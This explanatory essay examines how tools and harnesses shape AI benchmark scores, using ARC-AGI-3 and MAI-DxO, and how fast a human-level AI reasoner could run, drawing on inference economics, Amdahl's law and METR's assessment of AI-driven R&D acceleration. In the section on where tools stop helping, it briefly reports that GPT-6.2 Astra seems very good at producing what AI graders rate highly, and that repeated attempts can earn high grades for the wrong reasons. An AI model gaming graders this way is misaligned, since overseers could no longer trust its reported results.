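Researchers can measure what a tool adds by running the same model with and without it. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an early OpenAI model, school arithmetic word problems. It got 65.6% right when it worked out the answers in text and 72.0% when it wrote a short program for Python to run. The researchers then put much larger numbers into the problems, which left the required reasoning unchanged. The score in text fell to 23.1%, while the score with Python fell only to 61.2%. About half of the failures in text on these larger-number problems were therefore calculation errors that Python removed.

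Newer models calculate better without tools, so a calculator helps them less. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reported that o3 scored 88.9% on a mathematics competition for school students without tools and 98.4% with Python. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, Python and web browsing raised o3's score only from 20.3% to 24.9%. GPT-5, released four months later, gained more from similar tools, improving from 24.8% to 35.2%. The two models had similar scores without tools, so GPT-5's larger gain may mean that it was better at deciding what to search for and what to believe.

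### Why ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the setup

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But it scored only 70.3% in the test's standard setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The difference came from what the harness let the model remember between moves, not from a calculator or a search engine.

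ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The 100% score came from a different setup, called a provider adapter, which uses features the developer built for that model. With OpenAI's adapter, the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compaction shortens the history when it gets too long.

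ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the September version, in both setups and at several levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

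With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning and only its notes, and it cost less. On the games it solved in both setups, Astra used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

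Other companies' models show similar gaps. Faisal gives 49.8% and 97.5% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Strands Agents reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness it develops and 30.16% without it. Strands Agents was reporting on its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

GPT-6 Astra's score of close to 100% seems to reflect both the model and the harness, the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the harness, which does explain the gap between the two runs, since the weights were the same. But keeping the reasoning and compacting the history took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. That is far enough below Astra's score to suggest that the model mattered too, although the two models played different sets of games, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

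Code can also help a much smaller model. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open model played each game by writing and running Python. According to Faisal, the same lab had won the final competition by December with a score of 72.56%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for best paper with a system that keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code.

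### What a fair comparison would include

If the same model can score 70% or 100%, it is unclear which score belongs to the model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that this question makes little sense, because intelligence belongs to the person or model together with its tools. On this view, testing a tool-using model without its tools is like testing a literate person who may not write anything down. Krakauer points out that human brains have hardly changed in the last 50,000 years, and that people became much more capable because they accumulated tools such as writing, mathematical notation and libraries.

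Krakauer also offers statistical evidence from the scores of 39 language models on 14 tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. A similar factor accounted for 92% of the variation on five tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among models from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this drop to tools such as code interpreters, which had begun to take over routine procedures and left the models to specialise in reasoning across fields of knowledge.

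The statistics are a weak basis for this explanation. Krakauer warns that the samples are small, with only seven models in each of the two groups. A single model, DeepSeek V3, caused most of the shift in what the general factor measured. The tests were also designed for models without tools, so they can't directly measure what tools took over. Most models scored near the top on some of the older tests, which could by itself weaken the correlations.

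The argument about literate people does not depend on these figures, and it is more convincing. A test of whether a machine outperforms people at a job should give both sides the equipment they would normally use. The thought experiment also needs a comparison of the model with and without tools, to show how much the tools contribute.

ARC Prize publishes both sets of scores for much the same reason. Its standard setup compares models on equal terms, and the adapter shows what each can do with its developer's own features. The adapter arguably also makes the comparison with people fairer, since the human testers did not forget their thoughts after every move. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The roughly 500 testers were members of the public, though, and ARC Prize did not select them for puzzle skill. They also had no code interpreter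 or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

### MAI-DxO and the physicians without references

In 2025 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The paper behind the claim, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each starts with a few lines about a patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, all of which cost money. A language model that has the full case report releases a finding only when the physician or AI asks for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

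MAI-DxO is a harness that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. The researchers compared it with 21 general physicians from the United States and Britain, who had 5 to 20 years of experience and worked on 56 of the cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
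|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel mostly saved money. In its cheaper setting, it was only about one point more accurate than o3 alone but cut the cost by more than two thirds. Even without the panel, o3 had nearly all of the advantage over the physicians.

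The researchers had told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, though doctors normally look things up when a case puzzles them. The researchers could not remove what o3 had learned from the medical literature in training. By Krakauer's standard, the study compared physicians without their equipment to a model that still had much of its own.

An experiment on similar cases suggests how much the missing references mattered. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for cases from the same journal. Their lists included the right diagnosis about a third of the time unaided, and 44.4% of the time with search engines and standard medical references. A language model working alone included it 59.1% of the time. These clinicians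 saw each case all at once, so the results don't transfer exactly. But if references had helped Microsoft's physicians by a similar margin, about ten percentage points, they would still have been far behind the AI system.

The choice of physicians may matter more. A general physician would usually refer such a patient to a specialist, and the thought experiment's standard is the top expert in the field. A fair test would give the cases to suitable specialists and let them use their references. It would also include healthy people and patients with minor complaints. Every patient in Microsoft's test had something unusual, so it could not show how often MAI-DxO would raise a false alarm.

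### Where tools stop helping

Tool output can be wrong. A program may calculate the wrong quantity, a web page may be false, and a simulation may leave out something important. Once the harness copies an error into the context window, later steps may build on it. An expert would guard against this by checking the answer by a second method, as the model in the factoring example did when it multiplied the factors back together. A human-level reasoner should be about as suspicious of tool output as the expert, and so should miss about as many errors.

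Many tasks also lack a good checker. No program can determine whether a novel is any good or whether a company should enter a new market, and the market decision may take years to prove right or wrong. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected the model to do best in "verifiable domains" and to have many problems with open-ended work. Marcus is a longstanding critic of language models, but ARC Prize similarly says that the games in its own test have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Where no checker exists, the chance of getting through 100 steps falls back towards 37%.

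Developers often fill this gap by having another model grade the work, but a system that makes thousands of attempts will eventually find answers that get high grades for the wrong reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. However, Mowshowitz also quotes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Astra's alignment score was four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

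Deciding when to ask for permission takes judgement, since an assistant that asks about everything is not much use. So does choosing which conjecture to attack, or deciding whether another scan is worth the cost and discomfort to the patient. Software can help with the arithmetic behind these decisions, but the reasoner has to make them, and the assembled system is no better at making them than a top expert.

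## Speed: how fast a human-level reasoner could run

A faster reasoner could reach the same decision sooner or consider more options before a deadline, but its judgement would not improve. The relevant measure is *serial speed*, the rate at which a single chain of thought advances, usually given in tokens per second. This differs from total output, since a data centre may generate billions of tokens an hour while each customer receives only a few dozen per second.

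### The clock-speed fallacy

Bostrom's ratio of ten million compares the speed of a single step in a processor with that of a single step in a neuron. Computers and brains need very different numbers of steps to do the same task, so it is a mistake to treat the ratio as a measure of how much faster an AI could think. Ege Erdil, who has modelled the economics of AI for the research institute Epoch AI, explained this in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

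Most language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but even fetching a number takes many ticks. On Nvidia's A100, it takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory on the chip and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Even the smallest multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

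The model also has to do many of these multiplications in order. Its calculations pass through a stack of layers, each of which needs the result of the layer before, and it can't choose the next token until they have passed through the last one. With 100 layers and at least two successive multiplications in each, a complete pass takes

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens per second. The model can't start on the next token early, because that token depends on this one. By this measure the model "ticks" 50 times a second, more slowly than a neuron, which Bostrom put at 200. That comparison is no fairer than the original one, since a complete pass through a language model does far more than one firing of a neuron.

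Erdil also compared brains and models by total computation. One common estimate puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and a leading model at the time needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations to produce each token. Hardware with a brain's capacity could therefore have run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the day thought faster than people. This goes too far, because a brain can't use its capacity to write text at anything like that rate. But the comparison does show that a machine can write much faster than a person without doing more computation per second.

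### A formula for serial speed

Erdil later worked out how fast a model can run in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025). To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the time per token is whichever of the two takes longer:

time per token = max(*p* × *N* ÷ *B*, 2 × *N* × *b* ÷ *C*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and *b* is the number of separate texts it works on at once. The 2 is there because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition.

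Take a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, such as Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and run it on Nvidia's H100 chip. The weights take up 140 gigabytes and the chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading them once takes

140 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 41.8 milliseconds,

or about 24 tokens per second. At 990 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic for a single text takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes on reading memory. The single chip is notional, since a real H100 holds only 80 gigabytes and the model would need at least two.

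Splitting the weights among *n* chips divides the reading time by *n*, because each chip reads only its own share. But the chips then have to combine their partial results. Each layer has four successive matrix multiplications with an exchange after each, which makes 320 exchanges per token for a model with 80 layers. In each exchange, the chips pass data around a ring twice, and every hop from one chip to the next takes about a microsecond. The weights are cut both lengthwise and crosswise, so a ring includes only about √*n* of the chips. For a single text, the time per token becomes

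320 × 2 microseconds × (√*n* − 1) + 41.8 milliseconds ÷ *n*

| Chips | Reading memory | Communicating | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | 0 | 41.8 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.4 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 12.3 ms | 82 |

More chips help at first, but they eventually slow the model down, however much money its owner has. Reading time shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, while communication time keeps growing. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the best number:

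*n*^(3/2) = 41.8 milliseconds ÷ 320 microseconds ≈ 131, so *n* ≈ 26.

The slowdown in the last row is probably an overestimate, because a cluster of that size would switch from rings to a branching network, which needs fewer hops.

At top speed, the chips spend more time communicating than reading memory. Some models run two parts of each layer side by side, which can halve the number of exchanges. In the formula, halving the exchanges raises the top speed from 236 to about 360 tokens per second. Doubling memory speed instead raises it only to about 310.

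Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* gives two rules of thumb. Speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling it takes eight times the bandwidth. The first rule matches some measurements well. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

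Both rules apply to *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token and so run faster than their size suggests. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. According to Epoch AI, this can double a large model's speed without making the output worse or more expensive.

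Long contexts, however, slow the model down. To generate each new token, the chips have to read the weights and the numbers stored for all the earlier tokens. A model built like Llama 3 70B stores about a third of a megabyte per token of context, so at around 430,000 tokens the chips would have as much stored context to read as weights. The assembled system's large working memory would therefore reduce its speed somewhat.

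### What extra speed costs

In the worked example, one pass on a single chip takes 41.8 milliseconds. On 26 chips, it takes 4.2 milliseconds, so it is ten times as fast but uses about 110 milliseconds of chip time (26 × 4.2), or 2.6 times as much. On 100 chips, the pass uses about 15 times as much chip time as on one chip and is slower than on 26.

The cost per token also depends on how many texts the chips process in each pass. They could process about 300 at once before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. Erdil assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, a million tokens on 26 chips would cost about $61 if the chips processed one text at a time and about 20 cents if they processed 300 at once.

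In practice, the links between chips can't carry the results of 300 texts quickly enough, so a fast service has to handle fewer texts at a time and charge each customer more. In 2024 the provider Fireworks served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens, which is within this range.

Customers can now pay twice the usual price to run GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*.

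### Speeds in 2026

| Model and service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 to 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to about 380 to 430 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model | Over 1,000 |

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens per second for a select group of customers. The company described this as up to 14 times the model's standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

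The service runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which other manufacturers cut dozens of chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, so the weights never have to travel from separate memory chips. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers, and the calculations for a token pass from one wafer to the next. This shortens both delays in Erdil's formula, since the weights are close to the circuits that use them and most of the communication happens within a wafer.

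It takes a lot of silicon, though. Llama 3 70B, at 140 gigabytes, would fill four wafers. GPT-5.5, at Li's rough estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, would need more than 100 even at one byte per parameter.

GPT-6 Astra got an Ultrafast service in October, this time on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, gives its speed as up to eight times that of the standard service. Artificial Analysis independently measured the standard service at 54 tokens per second, and Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to AI providers, lists 47 on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. Eight times those speeds would be about 380 to 430 tokens per second. Ordinary GPUs can therefore come within a factor of two of the wafers, at least on these two models. OpenAI used its internal models to improve the software that runs on the GPUs, so AI systems are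 already helping to make themselves faster.

Smaller models run even faster. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model that OpenAI released in February, generates over 1,000 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. But smaller models usually reason less well, so their speed shows little about how fast an expert-level reasoner could run.

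The Ultrafast figures are maximums from companies with a commercial interest in them. They also measure how fast the model writes, not how fast it finishes a job. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks only 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode.

### Converting tokens into human terms

At three quarters of a word per token, 54 tokens per second is 2,430 words a minute and 750 is 33,750. How many times human speed that is depends on which human activity you choose:

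| Human activity | Words per minute | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 words of a novel in an eight-hour day | 2 | 1,200 times | 16,000 times |
| Typing | 40 | 61 times | 840 times |
| Speaking | 150 | 16 times | 225 times |
| Reading | 250 | 10 times | 135 times |
| Inner speech | 4,000 | 0.6 times | 8 times |

The last row comes from an experiment that Rodney Korba published in 1990. People solved word problems silently, recalled the fragments of inner speech they had used, and then expanded these into full sentences. The expanded sentences corresponded to more than 4,000 words a minute. Korba relied on people's own reports, which may have included thoughts they never had while solving the problems. But most people have grasped in a second something that takes a minute to explain. If Korba's figure is anywhere near right, a model that has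 to write out its reasoning in full at standard speed is slower than a person thinking silently.

"Human reading speed" has no fixed value. Epoch AI uses it to mean 10 tokens per second, which would be 450 words a minute. Erdil's post on clock speeds describes 50 tokens per second as not far from human reading speed, although that is nine times the ordinary rate of 250 words a minute.

The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister looked for a measure that would work for any activity, so in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) they calculated how much information people express through their actions. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist expresses about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar results for activities as different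 as playing video games and memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded.

A token is about four characters long and carries about four bits of information. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol expresses about 220 bits per second at standard speed and 3,000 in Ultrafast mode, which is 22 and 300 times the human rate of about 10 bits per second. But Zheng and Meister measured only what a person expresses, and people process much more information internally. They estimate that the senses deliver about a billion bits per second. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a pawn has expressed only a few bits.

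What one would really like to know is how long the reasoner takes to do the thinking that an expert does in a minute. That depends on how many tokens it needs:

speed relative to the expert = tokens per second × 60 ÷ tokens per expert-minute

If GPT-5.6 Sol needs 200 tokens to match a minute of an expert's thought, the amount a person could say aloud in that time, it is 16 times faster than the expert at standard speed and 225 times faster in Ultrafast mode. If it needs 1,000 tokens, the figures fall to 3 and 45. If it needs 10,000, because it has to spell out and double-check what the expert sees at a glance, it is slower than the expert at standard speed, at 0.3 times the expert's pace, and 4.5 times as fast in Ultrafast mode.

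Nobody has a general figure for tokens per expert-minute, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. By the formula, a model generating 750 tokens per second would have to reproduce an expert's minute in 450 to 4,500 tokens to reach Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed, which seems plausible for many kinds of work. At 54 tokens per second, it would have only 32 to 324 tokens, which would leave almost no room for false starts.

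A machine could reach human level and still be slower than people. In the discussion under Erdil's post, one commenter claimed that whenever AI has managed to do a task, it has done it far faster than humans. Someone replied that chess in 1997 was a counterexample. At the time, programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if given orders of magnitude more time. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov that year, could play at his pace because it ran on a supercomputer.

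People also have the advantage in short exchanges. In the tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra took 2.46 seconds to start its answer even at its quickest setting, while people in conversation usually reply within a fraction of a second. On long jobs the machine has the advantage because it doesn't sleep. A person who works 40 hours a week is at work for less than a quarter of the week, so a machine that thought no faster would still get through about four times as much.

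### Gwern's routes to lower latency

Today's speeds are far below the limit, according to the essayist Gwern Branwen. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts with a demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. That speed is six times the best case for H100s in Erdil's formula. Gwern then lists ten ways to increase speed further.

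Several possible speedups reduce the number of tokens the model has to write. People designed today's programming languages for human readers, with long names and a lot of repetition. A language for models could have an enormous standard library and express a program in a few dense symbols. Developers could also make the model's reasoning much terser by training it to reason in *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses internally, instead of words, and then to compress that reasoning into a few passes through the model. A system could also use its waiting time, for example by preparing replies to a user's most likely answers before the user types one.

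Other methods make each pass through the model faster. Engineers can store weights less precisely, remove the ones that matter least, merge several layers into one wide layer, or let the model stop partway through its layers when a token is easy to predict. They can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

The rest change the hardware. Chips can run at higher clock speeds with enough cooling. A chip designed only for language models would waste less time than a more general one, and a manufacturer could build one model's weights permanently into the circuits. Gwern also suggests retraining a model until it becomes a single network of logic gates with no separate layers to wait for, or computing with light instead of electricity.

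With all of these combined, Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if the task took 10 milliseconds, 150 times less than the 1.5 seconds in the demonstration. A model could then write and run a custom program in less time than a message takes to cross the internet and return. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't imply a 150-fold rise in serial speed, because the system could also use fewer tokens. At 1,500 tokens per second, the demonstration used at most about 2,250 tokens. A system that needed only 100 tokens would have to write 10,000 per second, about seven times the demonstration's speed.

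The hardware routes suit the thought experiment best because most of them, such as better cooling, leave the model as it is. Removing weights, shrinking the model or hiding its reasoning might weaken it to below expert level. Gwern suggests running ten of the shrunken models side by side and having another pick the best answer, which could make up for some of the loss. That works only if the model that picks can recognise the best answer, and many tasks lack such a reliable checker. Gwern also points out that speed can make up for weaker intelligence, especially in contests, but that is a different advantage from expert reasoning at high speed.

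### Physical limits

The chips in Erdil's example communicate far more slowly than the speed of light allows. Each hop takes a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres, while neighbouring chips may be less than a metre apart. Most of the delay comes from the electronics and software at either end. If memory speed stayed the same but engineers cut each hop to 50 nanoseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel through ten metres of cable, the formula would give about 1,600 tokens per second on 190 chips.

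An engineer who works on AI chips described a much more extreme design in the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Today's chips reuse the same circuits for different weights. The engineer imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight, so that it would never have to fetch anything from memory. For a model with 175 billion parameters, that would take as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, and the engineer thought it could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

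Another commenter objected that the speed of light would become a limit at that scale. A single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that the multipliers would be spread over many smaller chips connected by optical links, and that the groups of chips for each layer could sit close together.

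Distance would still limit the speed of the smaller design. At about 1,000 square millimetres of silicon per H100, the machine would cover about 300 square metres. GPT-3, a model of that size, has 96 layers, so each layer would take up about three square metres if the chips lay flat. Light takes about six nanoseconds to cross a square of that area, and over half a microsecond to cross all 96 in turn. That would limit the machine to a little under two million tokens per second, which is over 2,000 times the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because using the same silicon and power to run many slower systems that share hardware would earn far more.

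## Why faster thinking does not finish work in proportion

Even a machine that wrote two million tokens per second would spend much of its time waiting for programs to run, colleagues to reply, and cells in a dish to divide. As the machine thinks faster, these waits take up a growing share of each job, and each further gain in speed saves less time.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose an expert spends eight hours of a ten-hour job thinking and two hours waiting for test results. An AI that thinks ten times faster does the thinking in 48 minutes but still waits two hours. It finishes in 2 hours 48 minutes, about 3.6 times faster than the expert. Even if its thinking took no time, it would be only five times faster.

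Programmers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

As *k* grows, *f* ÷ *k* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips gives a real case. Its tokens came up to 14 times faster, but the professional tasks that Er reports on, from a benchmark called GDPval, went only 5.6 times faster. Solving the formula for *f* gives

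*f* = (1 − 1 ÷ 5.6) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.88

At standard speed, then, the model spent about 88% of its time producing tokens. The other 12% went on work that the new chips did not speed up, probably including running programs and opening files. However fast it produced tokens, the model could finish the tasks at most about 8.7 times sooner than at standard speed. In Ultrafast mode it already spends nearly two thirds of its time on that other work.

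The limit of 8.7 is uncertain because 14 is the model's maximum speedup, and its average during the test may have been lower. If the model averaged only eight times its standard speed, *f* would be 0.94 and the limit about 16.

Programming agents may have less to gain. Martin Alderson, who has spent much of a career making software faster, roughly estimated the time for one turn of a coding agent, from the user's request to approval. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes 40 seconds to write, its tools take 15 seconds to run and the user takes 10 seconds to review the result. At 250 tokens per second, the writing takes 8 seconds and the whole turn falls from 65 seconds to 33, so a model five times faster makes the agent about twice as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the tools and the review would still take 25 seconds, which limits the speedup to 2.6 times.

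The user's review takes up 15% of the slower turn and 30% of the faster one. As the model gets faster, its owner therefore gains proportionally more by skipping the review.

This table applies the formula to thinking that becomes 10 or 100 times faster, the range that Amodei expects for powerful AI:

| Share of time spent thinking | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
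| 62% (Alderson's coding agent) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 88% (GDPval) | 4.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The two middle rows start from an AI that already writes much faster than a person, so they understate its advantage over people. If a programmer needed ten minutes to think through and type what Alderson's agent writes in one turn, plus the same 25 seconds for tools and review, thinking and typing would take up 96% of the programmer's time. The agent would be about 10 times as fast as the programmer at 50 tokens per second and 19 times as fast at 250. Because the 25 seconds for tools and review would remain, it could never be more than 25 times as fast.

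### What each field waits for

Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting. A mathematician mostly thinks, reads and writes, and the main delays for an AI come from running a short program or a proof checker. Alderson says mathematical research is a likely exception to the limits on coding agents, because it can use huge amounts of reasoning.

Software developers wait for tests to run, and a faster language model does not shorten that wait because the tests run on ordinary computers. A small test may take seconds, but the full tests for a large system can take hours. Some faults appear only after people have used the program for weeks.

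In biology the waits are much longer. Amodei, a former biologist, writes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years. A study of long-term outcomes can take decades. Scientists also often need the result of one experiment to design the next, so the waits add up.

New drugs also need trials and regulatory approval. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before a request for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. If six months of a four-year wait were planning, analysis and paperwork that an AI could do instantly, approval would still take three and a half years.

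Faster thinking would speed up AI research less than software development but more than medicine. Researchers have to train models to find out which of their ideas work, and the largest training runs take weeks or months. Unlike medical researchers, who have to wait for a patient's lungs to heal, they can shorten the queue for experiments by buying more chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up this kind of work comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They published the report in November 2026, but they say Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

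Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

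Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training does not explain the change. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI's help alone would have raised the pace by about 70%.

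These figures describe people working with AI, not an assembled system working alone. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI working without people cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The models may also reason better than human experts at some steps, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from speed.

METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

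### Why doubling progress may take ten times the speed

To double the pace of AI progress, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much:

1. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers' ideas improve only the efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
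2. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress in efficiency is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). With the same computing power, making that progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess is that it now takes about ten times as much as it would have without AI.

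Figures from Genewein and colleagues lead to a similar result for the first step. They estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year and that efficiency triples, for a combined factor of 12. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a factor of 144 (12 × 12). If computing power still grows fourfold that year, efficiency has to improve 36-fold. At the old rate, that would take about 3.3 years, so efficiency would have to improve about 3.3 times as fast.

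Cotra compares the result to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That speedup is very close to the one in the thought experiment, and on this estimate it only doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic's staff informally report getting about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models. This fits Cotra's estimate, but self-reports can be badly wrong. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls a 2025 METR study in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

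Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers produce ideas faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

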